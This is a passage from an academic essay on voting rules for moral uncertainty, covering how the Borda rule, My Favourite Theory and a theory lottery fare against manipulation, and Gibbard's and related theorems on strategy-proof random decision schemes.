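With three options, such a line exists only if at least one option is nobody's last choice. On the rankings we assumed for Kira, the linguine is such an option, and the middle-voter rule selects it. So some of the cases where a compromise looks most attractive do not require a lottery. But the delegates have to accept the line beforehand, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that we cannot make preferences single-peaked when they are not. Rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked would only force some voters to misreport.

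### Can a theory misreport its ranking?

The theorem is about voters who want something and can choose what to report. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, denies that moral theories are voters of this kind. He discusses a manager, Jason, who has three applicants for a job. Applicant A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason's credences are as follows:

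| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B |

The Borda totals are 100 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so Jason hires C, whom virtue theory ranks last. If a delegate for virtue theory reported the ranking B, A, C, the totals would be 70, 120 and 110, and B would get the job. MacAskill concedes that critics often dismiss the Borda rule because it is so easy to manipulate this way, but he replies that "theories aren't agents" and so cannot conceal their rankings. He adds that if Jason pretended a theory ranked the applicants differently, he would only be deceiving himself.

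This reply affects which voting rule MacAskill recommends. Condorcet rules are harder to manipulate than most, and voting theorists often count this as an advantage. MacAskill and colleagues give it no weight when they compare those rules with the Borda rule.

Newberry and Ord do imagine delegates who bargain and vote, but they reach a similar conclusion. They note that most voting systems reward misreporting, and suggest that a person could avoid the problem by stipulating that her imaginary delegates are honest, just as she can stipulate what they know.

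I think someone who reasons alone and in good faith has no use for a rule that gives delegates an incentive to reveal their true rankings, because she already has those rankings. If she draws lots, she loses the compromises that the Borda rule can select and gains no protection that she needs. That protection could be useful when someone with a stake in the result supplies the rankings.

#### Advocates with their own aims

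A hospital might appoint people to its ethics committee to represent different moral traditions. Each member knows her tradition better than the others do, and the chair often has to take her word for how it ranks the options, though there is no guarantee that she will be honest. After a few meetings, members can also guess how their colleagues will vote.

Conitzer and Walsh describe several harms that strategic voting can cause, even when nobody objects to it in principle. Voters may abandon an option that most of them like because they expect it to lose. The ballots no longer show how much support each option had, which makes it harder to find a better option next time. Well-informed voters gain influence over less well-informed ones, and everyone spends effort on tactics. An ethics committee has particular reason to worry about ballots that misrepresent support, since one purpose of its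 votes may be to record what each tradition recommends.

Some computer scientists have hoped that successful lies would be too hard to find. For a few rules, including instant-runoff voting, it can be computationally intractable to determine whether a useful lie exists. But Procaccia and colleagues describe a simple method for the Borda rule. The voter ranks the option she wants to win first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking the first. If she can complete the ballot this way, it is a successful vote, and if she gets stuck, there is none. Computational difficulty doesn't protect a committee with three options anyway, because a member can try all six possible rankings without ties.

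#### Self-serving reasoning

A lone decision-maker may also care which option wins. Suppose Jason went to the same school as applicant B and would like to hire him. He has to work out what compassion requires, and he might persuade himself that virtue theory favours B over A after all. B would then get the job, even though MacAskill is correct that Jason would be deceiving only himself.

The theory lottery does not prevent this. It is strategy-proof for a delegate who wants what her theory recommends, because a false first choice would make her theory's preferred option less likely to win. Jason does not want what virtue theory recommends, so he loses nothing by misrepresenting it. By moving B to the top of its ranking, he raises B's chance from 30 to 60 percent. If he did the same with all three theories, B would win for certain. My Favourite Theory makes it harder for him to cheat, since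 he would have to misrepresent consequentialism, his favourite, to change the result.

The lottery leaves a manipulator fewer judgements to distort, because only each theory's first choice matters. Under the Borda rule, he can get what he wants by adjusting second and third places, where a theory's implications are often least clear.

#### Systems made of parts

The advocates could also be components of an AI system, each promoting different values, that vote on the design of a more powerful successor. If they decide by majority, components with most of the votes could choose a successor that leaves out the values of the rest, and if they draw lots, the winner could choose one that promotes only its own values. Because neither strategy requires a false report, the designers would need to restrict which options the components can vote for, as well as give them a reason to be honest.

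### What a strategy-proof rule leaves open

A strategy-proof rule removes the incentive to misreport rankings. It takes the credences, the list of theories and the list of options as given, so someone who wants a particular result can still try to influence any of these. In a lottery, she can also tamper with the draw.

#### Inflated credences

Suppose a committee of three sets its credences by averaging those of its members, and the averages are 40, 35 and 25 percent for T1, T2 and T3 if all report honestly. One member wants B. Her actual credences are 60 percent in T2 and 20 percent in each of the others, but she claims to be certain of T2. The averages become roughly 33, 48 and 18 percent.

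Under My Favourite Theory, this exaggeration makes T2 the favourite and B the winner. A still wins under the Borda rule, by 133 points to 130. In the theory lottery, B's chance of winning rises from 35 to 48 percent.

The lottery resists inflated credences better than My Favourite Theory when two theories have nearly equal credence, because a small change in credence causes only a small change in the odds. The Borda rule does better still in this example, because someone would have to move more than 15 percentage points of credence from T1 to T2 to make B win. Like My Favourite Theory, though, the Borda rule has tipping points, and near one of them a slight exaggeration can change the winner. The lottery has no tipping points, but even a slight exaggeration has some effect, because each extra percentage point of credence in T2 adds a percentage point to B's chance.

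A committee could reduce the temptation to misreport credences by settling them before it knows the options. A member who always favours T2 could still overstate her confidence in it.

#### Splitting and merging theories

Splitting a theory can change the result of My Favourite Theory, as it did in Kira's case. If a person has 60 percent credence in one theory and 40 percent in another, someone who prefers the second can make it the favourite by dividing the first into two versions with 30 percent each. Someone who prefers the first can reverse this by merging the versions.

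Neither the theory lottery nor the Borda rule can be manipulated by splitting a theory into several versions, provided that the versions rank the options in the same way and divide the original theory's credence among them.

The second condition can fail. Suppose the person has no firm credences and gives every theory on her list an equal share. With two theories on the list, each gets one half. If someone persuades her to list one of them as two versions, that theory's combined share rises to two-thirds, and so does its chance of winning the lottery. The Borda rule would give it the same extra weight.

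#### Near-duplicate options

The Borda rule has a similar problem with options. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. She has 40 percent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, the push second and doing nothing last. She has 30 percent credence in each of two forms of Kantianism. Both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks the switch above the push and the other ranks them equally.

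Each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, which gives totals of 50 for the switch, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for the push. Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch either left or right, with the same effect. If she counts these as separate options, each scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins, so five people die.

Duplicates do not affect the theory lottery. Doing nothing has a 60 percent chance before and after the split, and the two ways of flicking the switch share the remaining 40 percent. My Favourite Theory is also unaffected, because Sophie's favourite theory, utilitarianism, recommends flicking the switch in either case.

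MacAskill and colleagues repair the Borda rule by giving each option a size, known as a measure, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the three original options have a size of 1/3 each, the two ways of flicking the switch have 1/6 each, and flicking the switch wins whether or not Sophie divides that option. They see no way to use a measure to solve the corresponding problem of splitting theories under My Favourite Theory.

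The repair lets a manipulator argue about the sizes of the options instead. If Sophie gives the push a size of 1/4 and the other two options 3/8 each, doing nothing scores 12.5 and the switch scores 10, so doing nothing wins again. MacAskill's thesis mentions several ways of defining the sizes but chooses none of them, relying instead on an intuitive sense of how large each option is. That may be enough for an honest person, but it would not settle a dispute between rival advocates.

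#### Choosing the agenda

Jason could also get the applicant he wants by changing the shortlist. The Borda rule selects C when all three applicants are on it. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, because virtue theory and non-consequentialism both rank B above C. Someone who wanted to hire B would therefore have a reason to declare A ineligible.

If A withdraws from the theory lottery, virtue theory's 30 percent goes to its second choice, B. B's chance rises from 30 to 60 percent and C's stays at 40. Removing an option from a lottery never reduces the chance of any remaining option, whereas under the Borda rule it can make the winner lose. But My Favourite Theory resists this kind of manipulation best. Jason's favourite theory ranks C first, so he hires C unless C withdraws.

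The order of voting can also matter. Suppose Jason gives most of his credence to theories that rank A above B, most to theories that rank B above C, and most to theories that rank C above A. If he compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the applicant left out of the first round always gets the job. For instance, A beats B by 70 to 30, and C then beats A by the same margin. A lottery avoids this if Jason draws one theory and follows it through both rounds. But if he draws a new theory for each round, he can raise A's chance from 30 to 54 percent by holding her back until the second round.

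Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide which motions the moral parliament considers. This is reasonable advice if the person deciding has no stake in the outcome, but it gives a great deal of power to someone who does.

#### Redrawing until the result pleases

A person who dislikes the outcome of a lottery can find a reason to run it again. In the 40/35/25 example, someone who wants B has a 35 percent chance of getting it from one draw. If she allows herself up to three draws and stops as soon as B comes up, her chance rises to about 73 percent (1 − 0.65³). With up to five draws, it is about 88 percent.

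The theory lottery is more vulnerable to repeated attempts than the Borda rule or My Favourite Theory, because a person who dislikes the result of one fair draw can make another and may get a different answer by chance. An observer who sees only the second draw cannot tell that there was a first. The other two methods always give the same answer for the same inputs, so a person who wants a different one has to change a credence, a ranking or an option, and an observer can ask her why.

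A committee could prevent this by committing to a single draw in front of witnesses. Someone deliberating alone would find it harder to prevent, especially if she uses the version of the lottery that permits another draw when the first theory ranks several options equally. If she dislikes the recommendation of the theory she draws, she only needs to convince herself that the theory ranks another option just as highly, and then she can draw again.

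## Gibbard's theorem on voting mixed with chance

The theory lottery keeps delegates honest by ignoring everything on their ballots except the first choice. A better rule might use chance to remove the incentive to lie while still counting second and third choices, so that a good compromise could win. In 1977 Gibbard worked out which rules remove that incentive, and they can make very little use of second and third choices in this way.

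### Rankings in, a lottery out

Gibbard considers a group that must choose exactly one option from a finite list. Each voter submits a ranking without ties, and a decision scheme turns the rankings into a lottery over the options. A deterministic rule is the special case in which every lottery gives some option a probability of 1.

Whether a voter gains from a lie depends on how she compares lotteries. Gibbard assumes that she attaches a utility to each option and prefers the lottery *p* with the highest expected utility:

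U(*p*) = *p*(*A*) × U(*A*) + *p*(*B*) × U(*B*) + …

A delegate's ballot shows only the order of the options, and many utility scales fit the same order. If she ranks them A, B, C, she might value them at 1, 0.9 and 0, or at 1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose an honest ballot gets her B for certain, while a false one gets her a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. The lie lowers her expected utility from 0.9 to 0.6 on the first scale but raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 on the second. Gibbard counts a scheme as manipulable if a lie could raise the voter's expected utility on at least one scale that fits her true ranking. To be strategy-proof, a scheme must therefore give her first choice at least as high a probability when she is honest as when she lies, and likewise for her first two choices combined, her first three, and so on.

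Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice* that this is a strong requirement, since a scheme can fail it because of contrived and highly unlikely utilities. This objection has less force for moral theories that only rank options, because they supply no utilities and so give no basis for calling some unlikely.

### Three schemes that keep voters honest

Gibbard gives three examples of strategy-proof schemes. The first is the random ballot drawn from a hat. The second puts the names of the options in the hat, draws two, and holds a majority vote between them. Lying cannot help here, because a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof. The third tosses a coin to decide which of the other two schemes to use.

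The schemes give these odds in the earlier example, where T1 (40 percent) ranks the options A, B, C, T2 (35 percent) ranks them B, A, C, and T3 (25 percent) ranks them C, A, B:

| Scheme, with votes weighted by credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Coin toss between the two | 53.3% | 34.2% | 12.5% |

The vote on a random pair seems better than the random ballot in this example. A beats both of its rivals and B beats C, so C has no chance, whereas the random ballot would select it a quarter of the time. But the vote on a random pair violates unanimity. If all three theories ranked A first, the person would still draw B and C one time in three, and A could not win. This failure becomes more likely as the number of options grows. With *m* options, the unanimous favourite is in the drawn pair with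 probability 2/*m*, so with ten options it loses four times out of five.

Zeckhauser suggested another strategy-proof scheme, in which each voter gets several ballots for her first choice, fewer for her second, and so on. With three options, each theory could put two ballots in the hat for its first choice and one for its second. In the example, A would have a 46.7 percent chance, B 36.7 percent and C 16.7 percent, in proportion to their Borda totals of 140, 110 and 50.

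Under the ordinary Borda rule, T2's delegate could make B win by moving A to the bottom of her ranking. Under this scheme, the same change leaves B's chance at 36.7 percent and moves 11.7 percentage points from A, her second choice, to C, her last. However, this scheme also violates unanimity, because an option that every theory ranks first gets only two-thirds of the ballots.

### The theorem and its corollaries

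Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. He calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and duple if only two options, fixed before anyone votes, can win. The random ballot mixes unilateral schemes, one for each voter, and the vote on a random pair mixes duple schemes, one for each pair.

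When there are at least three options, requiring unanimity rules out most of these mixtures. Suppose a mixture gives positive probability to a duple scheme that chooses between B and C. If every voter ranks A first, that scheme still picks B or C, so A is not certain to win. The mixture can therefore contain only unilateral schemes, and each of these must pick A when every voter ranks A first. Since a unilateral scheme responds to only one voter, it must pick A whenever that voter ranks A first, whatever the others do. That voter is the scheme's dictator, so the whole mixture is a random dictatorship.

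Gibbard credits a version of this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein and states it with ex post efficiency in place of unanimity. Ex post efficiency is the more demanding condition, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, note that unanimity is enough. The other corollaries concern ex ante efficiency and rules that make no use of chance:

| Condition added to strategy-proofness, with three or more options | Schemes that remain |
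|---|---|
| None | Mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes |
| Unanimity, or ex post efficiency | Random dictatorships |
| Ex ante efficiency | Ordinary dictatorships |
| No use of chance | Schemes in which one voter always gets her first choice among the possible winners, or only two options can win |

The last row is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which this argument proves in a new way. If a scheme never uses chance, all parts of the mixture must always give the same result, so the whole scheme is unilateral or duple.

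Gibbard's result largely holds even when a rule chooses a shortlist instead of a single winner. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that select a set of options, from which someone later picks one. If voters can have different beliefs about how likely each listed option is to be picked, random dictatorship is again the only rule that is both unanimous and strategy-proof, and every shortlist contains a single option. If all voters expect each listed option to have an even chance, the rule can also draw two voters and list both their favourites. Some further rules are possible with exactly three options and at least four voters, but not with four or more options.

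Gibbard thought any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions. Brandt considers the result much more positive than the deterministic theorem, because a random dictatorship can give every voter the same chance, whereas an ordinary dictatorship ignores every voter but one. Giving every voter the same chance is an advantage for a committee, but not for one person deciding among her own moral theories.

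### Why strategy-proofness leaves so little

The proof concerns what happens when one voter swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot. For example, a delegate might rank the options A, B, C, D and then swap B and C.

1. The swap can move probability only between B and C. If it raised A's chance, a delegate with the original ranking who cared almost exclusively about getting A would gain by making it. If it lowered A's chance, a delegate who honestly ranked C above B and cared almost exclusively about A would gain by reversing it. So A's chance cannot change. The same argument applied to delegates who care almost exclusively about avoiding D shows that D's chance cannot change either.
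2. The swap cannot lower C's chance. Whatever C lost, B would gain, and a delegate who prefers B to C could then help B by ranking it lower.
3. Other delegates can affect the size of the shift only by how they order B and C. Suppose one of them swaps A and B. By step 1, this leaves C's chance alone, whether or not the first delegate has already made her own swap. C therefore gains the same amount from the first delegate's swap in either case. Similar reasoning covers every pair except B and C.
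4. The shift is the sum of two separate parts. The first delegate could reach the same final ballot by moving B and C to the bottom, swapping them there and moving them back up. How the others order B and C makes no difference to the moves past A and D, so it can matter only for the swap at the bottom, where her order of A and D is irrelevant. One part of the shift therefore depends only on her own ranking, and the other only on how all the delegates order B and C.
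5. Gibbard gathers the parts that depend on one delegate's ranking into a unilateral scheme for that delegate. He gathers the parts that depend on the order of one pair into a duple scheme for that pair. Any probability left over goes to the same options whatever the ballots contain, which makes it trivially unilateral.

His third example shows how the two parts work. Suppose three delegates have equal weight and one of them changes her ballot from B, C, A to C, B, A. The coin selects the random ballot half the time, and her ballot is then drawn one time in three, so her change moves 1/6 of the probability from B to C whatever the others do. The other half of the time, her change matters only if B and C are drawn from the hat and the other two delegates disagree about them. If they disagree, another 1/6 moves from B to C.

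The first two steps also suffice for strategy-proofness. A delegate can turn her honest ballot into any false one through a series of swaps, each raising an option above an adjacent one she prefers. Each swap either leaves the probabilities unchanged or moves probability from the option she prefers to the other.

The separation into parts makes it hard to reward a compromise. Whether B is a good compromise between A and C depends on whether some delegates prefer B to A and others prefer B to C. A strategy-proof scheme can respond to one delegate's whole ranking, or to everyone's view of one pair, but it cannot combine several delegates' views of several pairs.

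### The lost compromise

In Zeckhauser's two-voter example, the compromise B was worth 0.9 to each voter and the draw only 0.5. Gibbard generalises the example to prove that ex ante efficiency requires an ordinary dictatorship. Suppose a random dictatorship draws one theory with probability *p*, where 0 < *p* < 1. This theory values A at 1 and C at 0, and all the others value C at 1 and A at 0. The draw is then worth *p* to the first theory and 1 − *p* to each of the others. If the first theory values B at more than *p* and the others value it at more than 1 − *p*, every theory prefers getting B for certain to the draw. Such values exist for every *p* in this range, so a random dictatorship is ex ante efficient only if it gives one theory all the probability.

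The loss can be much larger when there are many theories. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and they all rank the remaining option second. A random dictatorship never picks that option. If each voter values her favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, an even draw is worth 0.001 to each voter, while the shared second choice would be worth 0.9 to each.

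A person who divides her credence among many detailed theories is closer to this example than someone who considers only two or three, but her theories will rarely disagree so completely. Slightly different versions of utilitarianism usually recommend the same act, which then gets their combined share of the draw.

Zeckhauser's extra ballots would recover part of the loss in the two-theory case. Each of the three options would have a one-third chance of winning, which gives an expected value of about 0.63 under each theory. But if both theories ranked the same option first, it would win only two times out of three.

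Delegates can gain by misreporting their values if the person replaces the draw with any option that both delegates prefer to it. In Zeckhauser's example, this rule selects B. Suppose the first delegate actually values B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0, while the second still values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. If both report truthfully, the result is an even draw between B and C. The second delegate prefers that draw to B, so it stands, and the first delegate's expected value is 0.5. If the first delegate instead claims to prefer A to B, as in Zeckhauser's example, the rule selects B, which the first delegate values at 1.

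If both delegates are honest, the draw is between B and C. The second delegate values that draw at 0.95 and so refuses to settle for B. This leaves the first delegate with an even chance of B or C, which she values at 0.5. She does better by pretending that A is her favourite and B a close second. The draw would then be between A and C, which the second delegate values at only 0.5, so both delegates appear to prefer B to the draw, and the person adopts B. Even with the repair, the first delegate therefore gains by hiding that the compromise is her favourite.

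### Theories that supply magnitudes

Gibbard's schemes accept only rankings, which may seem unfair to theories that also specify how much better one option is than another. A utilitarian delegate could report that B is nearly as good as A, and a rule that used this information might recognise compromises more reliably. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) notes that a strategy-proof rule clearly has to ignore such strengths of preference if it does not use chance, but that the case of lotteries is less straightforward.

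In an unpublished 1980 paper, the economist Aanund Hylland studied voting schemes in which each voter reports a utility for every option. Dutta and colleagues scale each report from 0 for the voter's worst option to 1 for her best. This removes the arbitrary zero and unit, so the theorem does not depend on comparing one theory's units with another's. Hylland proved that any such scheme satisfying unanimity and strategy-proofness must still be a random dictatorship. Brandt (2026) reports in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* that replacing unanimity with full efficiency again leaves only ordinary dictatorship.

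Gibbard's proof does not carry over from rankings to utilities. The smallest change to a ranking is a swap of two neighbouring options, which affects only those two options' probabilities, whereas a small change in the utility of one option could in principle alter the probability of every option. Dutta and colleagues give a shorter proof than Hylland's. Their proof begins with two delegates, one who likes A best and one who likes B best but values A at almost 1 and all the other options clearly less.

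1. The second delegate could get A for certain by claiming that it is her favourite, because the scheme satisfies unanimity. This would be worth almost 1 to her, so honesty must be worth almost 1 as well. As her value for A approaches 1, all the probability must therefore go to A and B.
2. The way A and B divide this probability cannot depend on how the first delegate values the other options. If it did, she would report whatever values gave A the largest share.
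3. The division is the same if the first delegate is the one who is almost indifferent, and the same for every other pair of favourites. The first delegate's favourite therefore has a fixed share, λ, and the second's has 1 − λ.
4. Now suppose the delegates' favourites are A and B but a third option, C, also has some chance. If both delegates raise their value for C, its chance cannot fall, so we can assume that each values C almost as highly as her favourite. Consider a first delegate who really prefers C, with A close behind and B worthless. Honesty gives her a share of λ. If she pretends that A is her favourite, she avoids B with a probability of 1 − P(B), so strategy-proofness requires λ to be at least that large. The same argument for the second delegate requires 1 − λ to be at least 1 − P(A). Adding the two conditions gives P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1, which leaves nothing for C.
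5. For a larger group, the proof treats two of the delegates as one person who always submits the same report. It then shows that their combined share divides between them in fixed proportions.

The third step contained a mistake. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) explain in a correction, *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, that their argument had exchanged the order of two limits without justification. John Hegeman of Stanford University first pointed this out to them. They repaired half of the step, but for the other half they needed an extra assumption, such as that an option every voter ranks last has no chance of winning. The theorem does not depend on this proof alone, since Hylland had his own. Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, proves a related result differently and also allows voters to be indifferent between options.

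Hylland's theorem implies that if the person wants a strategy-proof vote that respects unanimity, she must treat a utilitarian delegate's 1, 0.9 and 0 exactly as she treats 1, 0.1 and 0, so a theory gains nothing from having magnitudes to report. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that every conceivable preference is possible. It shows that any strategy-proof rule that satisfies a continuity condition can use only the order in which voters rank the options.

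A common scale for all theories would not help, because delegates would still have an incentive to exaggerate. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) extends this point to a weaker standard of honesty, which requires only that telling the truth be a voter's best policy on average, given what they expect others to report. Only a dictatorship can meet this standard and also be efficient, in a sense that amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the voters' utilities, as expected choiceworthiness does with theories.

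The proof by Dutta and colleagues relies on delegates who are almost indifferent between two options, which leaves a small gap if utilities can differ only by multiples of some minimum amount, η. For this case, with two voters and three options, they construct a strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity and sometimes gives a compromise a chance of winning. The compromise must be worth at least 0.5 to both voters, and its chance can be at most η/(1 + η), or one in nine if utilities come in steps of one-eighth. The limit comes from the lie that defeated the repaired draw, in which a delegate hides that the compromise is her favourite. As the steps become finer, the chance shrinks towards zero, and Dutta and colleagues prove that every converging sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship.

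### Theories that rank options equally

Moral theories' rankings often contain ties. No Pork ranks Kira's linguine and her curry equally, and a theory that only lists prohibitions ranks all permitted acts equally. Gibbard's theorem does not apply directly to such theories. For example, serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's favourites, is strategy-proof but is not unilateral, duple or a mixture of the two. More than one voter can affect the result, because the henchman's ballot counts whenever the dictator has more than one favourite.

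When nobody reports a tie, a strategy-proof rule must still coincide with some fixed mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Gibbard thought this was bad enough, because such a rule would still make a large class of decisions in an unacceptable way. The corollary about ex ante efficiency also still holds, and it allows only rules under which a dictator always gets one of her favourites.

Nandeibam shows that when voters report utilities and may have ties, any unanimous and strategy-proof rule is what he calls a weak random dictatorship. Each voter has some chance of becoming a weak dictator, which means that one of her favourites always wins. But not every weak random dictatorship is strategy-proof. Suppose a person draws a theory at random and, if it has several favourites, settles the tie by a Borda vote among the other theories. The delegates of those other theories would then have the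 same reasons to lie as in any other Borda vote.

The two simplest ways to break ties each have a cost. Splitting the probability evenly among the drawn theory's favourites can select an option that is no better on any theory and worse on some, as Brandt notes. Drawing again prevents this and keeps delegates honest. Voting theorists call it random serial dictatorship. It can, however, produce a lottery that every theory would want to exchange for another. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example, which we can read as four theories with 25 percent credence each:

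| Theory | First | Next | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A and C equally | B | D | |
| T2 | B and D equally | A | C | |
| T3 | A | D | B | C |
| T4 | B | C | A | D |

If the person draws T3 first, she chooses A, and if she draws T4 first, she chooses B. If she draws T1 first, she keeps A and C and draws again. She then chooses A if she draws T2 or T3, and C if she draws T4. Drawing T2 first leads to B or D in the same way. Altogether, A and B each have a 5/12 chance, and C and D each have a 1/12 chance.

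An even chance of A or B would be better according to all four theories. For T1 and T2, the chance of a favourite would stay the same and the risk of the last choice would disappear. For T3, the chance of A would rise from 5/12 to 1/2, the chance of either A or D would stay at 1/2, and the chance of C would fall to zero. T4 would gain in the corresponding way. The even chance is better on every utility scale that fits the rankings. Yet no other option is at least as good as C on every theory, so a rule that excludes only dominated options would not exclude C.

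Brandl and colleagues prove that no way of breaking ties solves the problem. They consider rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that agree with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite. With at least four voters and four options, no such rule is both strategy-proof and free of lotteries that are worse in this sense. The result holds even if a lie counts as manipulation only when it benefits the voter on every utility scale that fits their true ranking, which makes strategy-proofness a much weaker requirement than Gibbard's.

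Their proof moves through thirteen sets of rankings, using efficiency and honesty to work out what the rule must do in each. In the last set, random dictatorship requires a 1/4 chance of A, 1/2 of B and 1/4 of C. The fourth voter, who ranks the options B, C, A, D, could pretend to like B and C equally. The earlier steps show that the rule would then give B and C a 1/2 chance each, so her lie would move a 1/4 chance from A, her third choice, to C, her second.

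A later theorem drops the requirement that the rule agree with random dictatorship when everyone has a single favourite. Brandt reports that the proof was found with the help of a computer and verified with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The theorem implies that a committee whose theories rank some options equally must accept either some waste or some reason to lie. A person reasoning alone already knows the true rankings, so she could keep the draw and replace a wasteful lottery with the better one.

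### How compelling the conditions are for moral theories

Unanimity is the hardest condition to reject. If every theory in which a person has any credence ranks the same act first, she has no moral reason to use a lottery that might select another. Unanimity therefore rules out the vote on a random pair and the extra ballots for second choices, at least as ways of making a final decision. Ex post efficiency is nearly as compelling, since it only forbids acts that every theory ranks below some other available act. Both conditions apply less often as she considers more theories, because one eccentric theory with tiny credence can break the agreement.

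The case for ex ante efficiency depends on how her theories evaluate risk. Drawing lots is itself an option, so if every theory ranks it below choosing B outright, it is dominated, and the reasoning behind ex post efficiency also counts against it. But if even one of her theories gives only an ordering of options, she cannot establish that they all rank B above the draw.

When all of a person's moral theories can evaluate gambles, only an ordinary dictatorship, such as My Favourite Theory, can be both ex ante efficient and strategy-proof. Someone deciding alone can avoid dictatorship by giving up strategy-proofness, which she does not need, but an ethics committee has a more difficult choice.

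Strategy-proofness in Gibbard's sense is also stricter than most committees need. It must hold for every possible set of rankings and every utility scale that fits them, including those of delegates who care almost exclusively about one option. A committee that knows which traditions its members represent can often exclude many of these cases in advance, and Gibbard's theorem does not show that a better rule is impossible for the cases that remain.

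The theorem also leaves open how much weight each theory should have. The probabilities in a random dictatorship must be fixed independently of the ballots, but they need not match the person's credences. My Favourite Theory, which gives one theory a probability of 1, meets this requirement as well as the theory lottery does. The probabilities do match her credences if she appoints a hundred delegates in proportion to them and treats all the delegates alike, because each must then have a 1 percent chance. She could instead weight theories by the squares of their credences, which would raise A's chance in the 40/35/25 example from 40 to about 46 percent. But splitting T1 into two equally credible versions would then lower A's chance to about 30 percent.

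Gibbard's theorem takes the credences themselves as given, so it offers no protection against someone who inflates them before the vote.

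## Weaker requirements and the better rules they allow

Gibbard's theorem applies to rules under which no possible delegate can gain by lying, not even one who cares only about her favourite option or one who is nearly indifferent between her top two. Someone who can rule out some of these delegates, or tolerate some of their lies, has more rules to choose from.

### Delegates who put their first choice far ahead

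Suppose a person divides a hundred delegates among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each, and 99 of the delegates favour the same option. The theory lottery still gives the last delegate's favourite a 1 percent chance, however terrible the others think it is. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proposes a rule that removes this chance. An option wins for certain if at most *k* delegates favour something else. Otherwise the person draws one ballot at random, as in the theory lottery.

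This gives some delegates a reason to lie. Let *k* be 5, so that 95 votes are enough for certain victory, and suppose that 94 delegates name X and five name Z. The remaining delegate likes Y best, X second and Z least. If she votes for Y, X has a 94 percent chance, Y 1 percent and Z 5 percent. If she votes for X, it wins for certain. The lie replaces a 1 percent chance of Y with X, which is a loss to her, and a 5 percent chance of Z with X, which is a gain. Honesty is her best policy only if the gap between her first and second choices is at least five times the gap between her second and last. In general, the rule is strategy-proof for delegates whose values satisfy

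u(1) − u(2) ≥ *k* × (u(2) − u(*m*))

where u(1) is the value of a delegate's first choice, u(2) that of her second and u(*m*) that of her last. If we set her first choice at 1 and her last at 0, her second choice must be worth no more than 1/(*k* + 1). That is 1/2 when *k* is 1, 1/6 when it is 5 and 1/11 when it is 10. Delegates who share the same ranking and values cannot gain by lying together either, so the guarantee extends to a theory with many delegates.

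A theory that requires one act and treats all the alternatives as about equally wrong meets this condition. Zeckhauser's two voters, who value the compromise at 0.9, do not meet it even when *k* is 1. So the rule is safe mainly when there is no good compromise.

Lederer has a second rule that does not become more demanding as *k* grows. An option wins for certain if more than half of the delegates name it. Otherwise, every option named by at least one delegate has an equal chance. This rule is strategy-proof for delegates whose second choice is worth no more than the average of all the options. It works poorly for moral theories because credences only determine whether there is a majority. If there is none, an option with 1 percent of the credence has the same chance as an option with 49 percent.

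Rules that use only the number of delegates who put each option in each position could not do much better than Lederer's first rule. Suppose there are five options and a delegate values her last four at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Lederer's rule gives her no reason to misreport her ranking if her favourite is worth at least 6 when *k* is 1, or at least 9 when *k* is 2. He proves that any rule of this kind would need a value of at least 6 in the first case and 8 in the second. Rules that use whole rankings can do slightly better. For four delegates and three options, he used a computer to find one that is strategy-proof if every second choice is worth between 1/3 and 2/3. It also rewards some compromises, since an option that two delegates rank first is certain to win if the other two, whose favourites differ, both rank it second.

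The hardest case is delegates who are nearly indifferent between their top two options. Suppose they value three options at 1, 0.99 and 0. An ex post efficient rule that is strategy-proof for such delegates cannot guarantee more than about a 97 percent chance to an option that 95 out of 100 delegates rank first. As the two highest values approach each other, this limit falls towards the 95 percent chance that the theory lottery already gives.

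#### Always electing the Condorcet winner

An ethics committee might want more than this and require a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Julia's retrial would be such a winner. Lederer shows that no such rule is strategy-proof with four or more options, even if the committee knows exactly how much each delegate values each place in her ranking.

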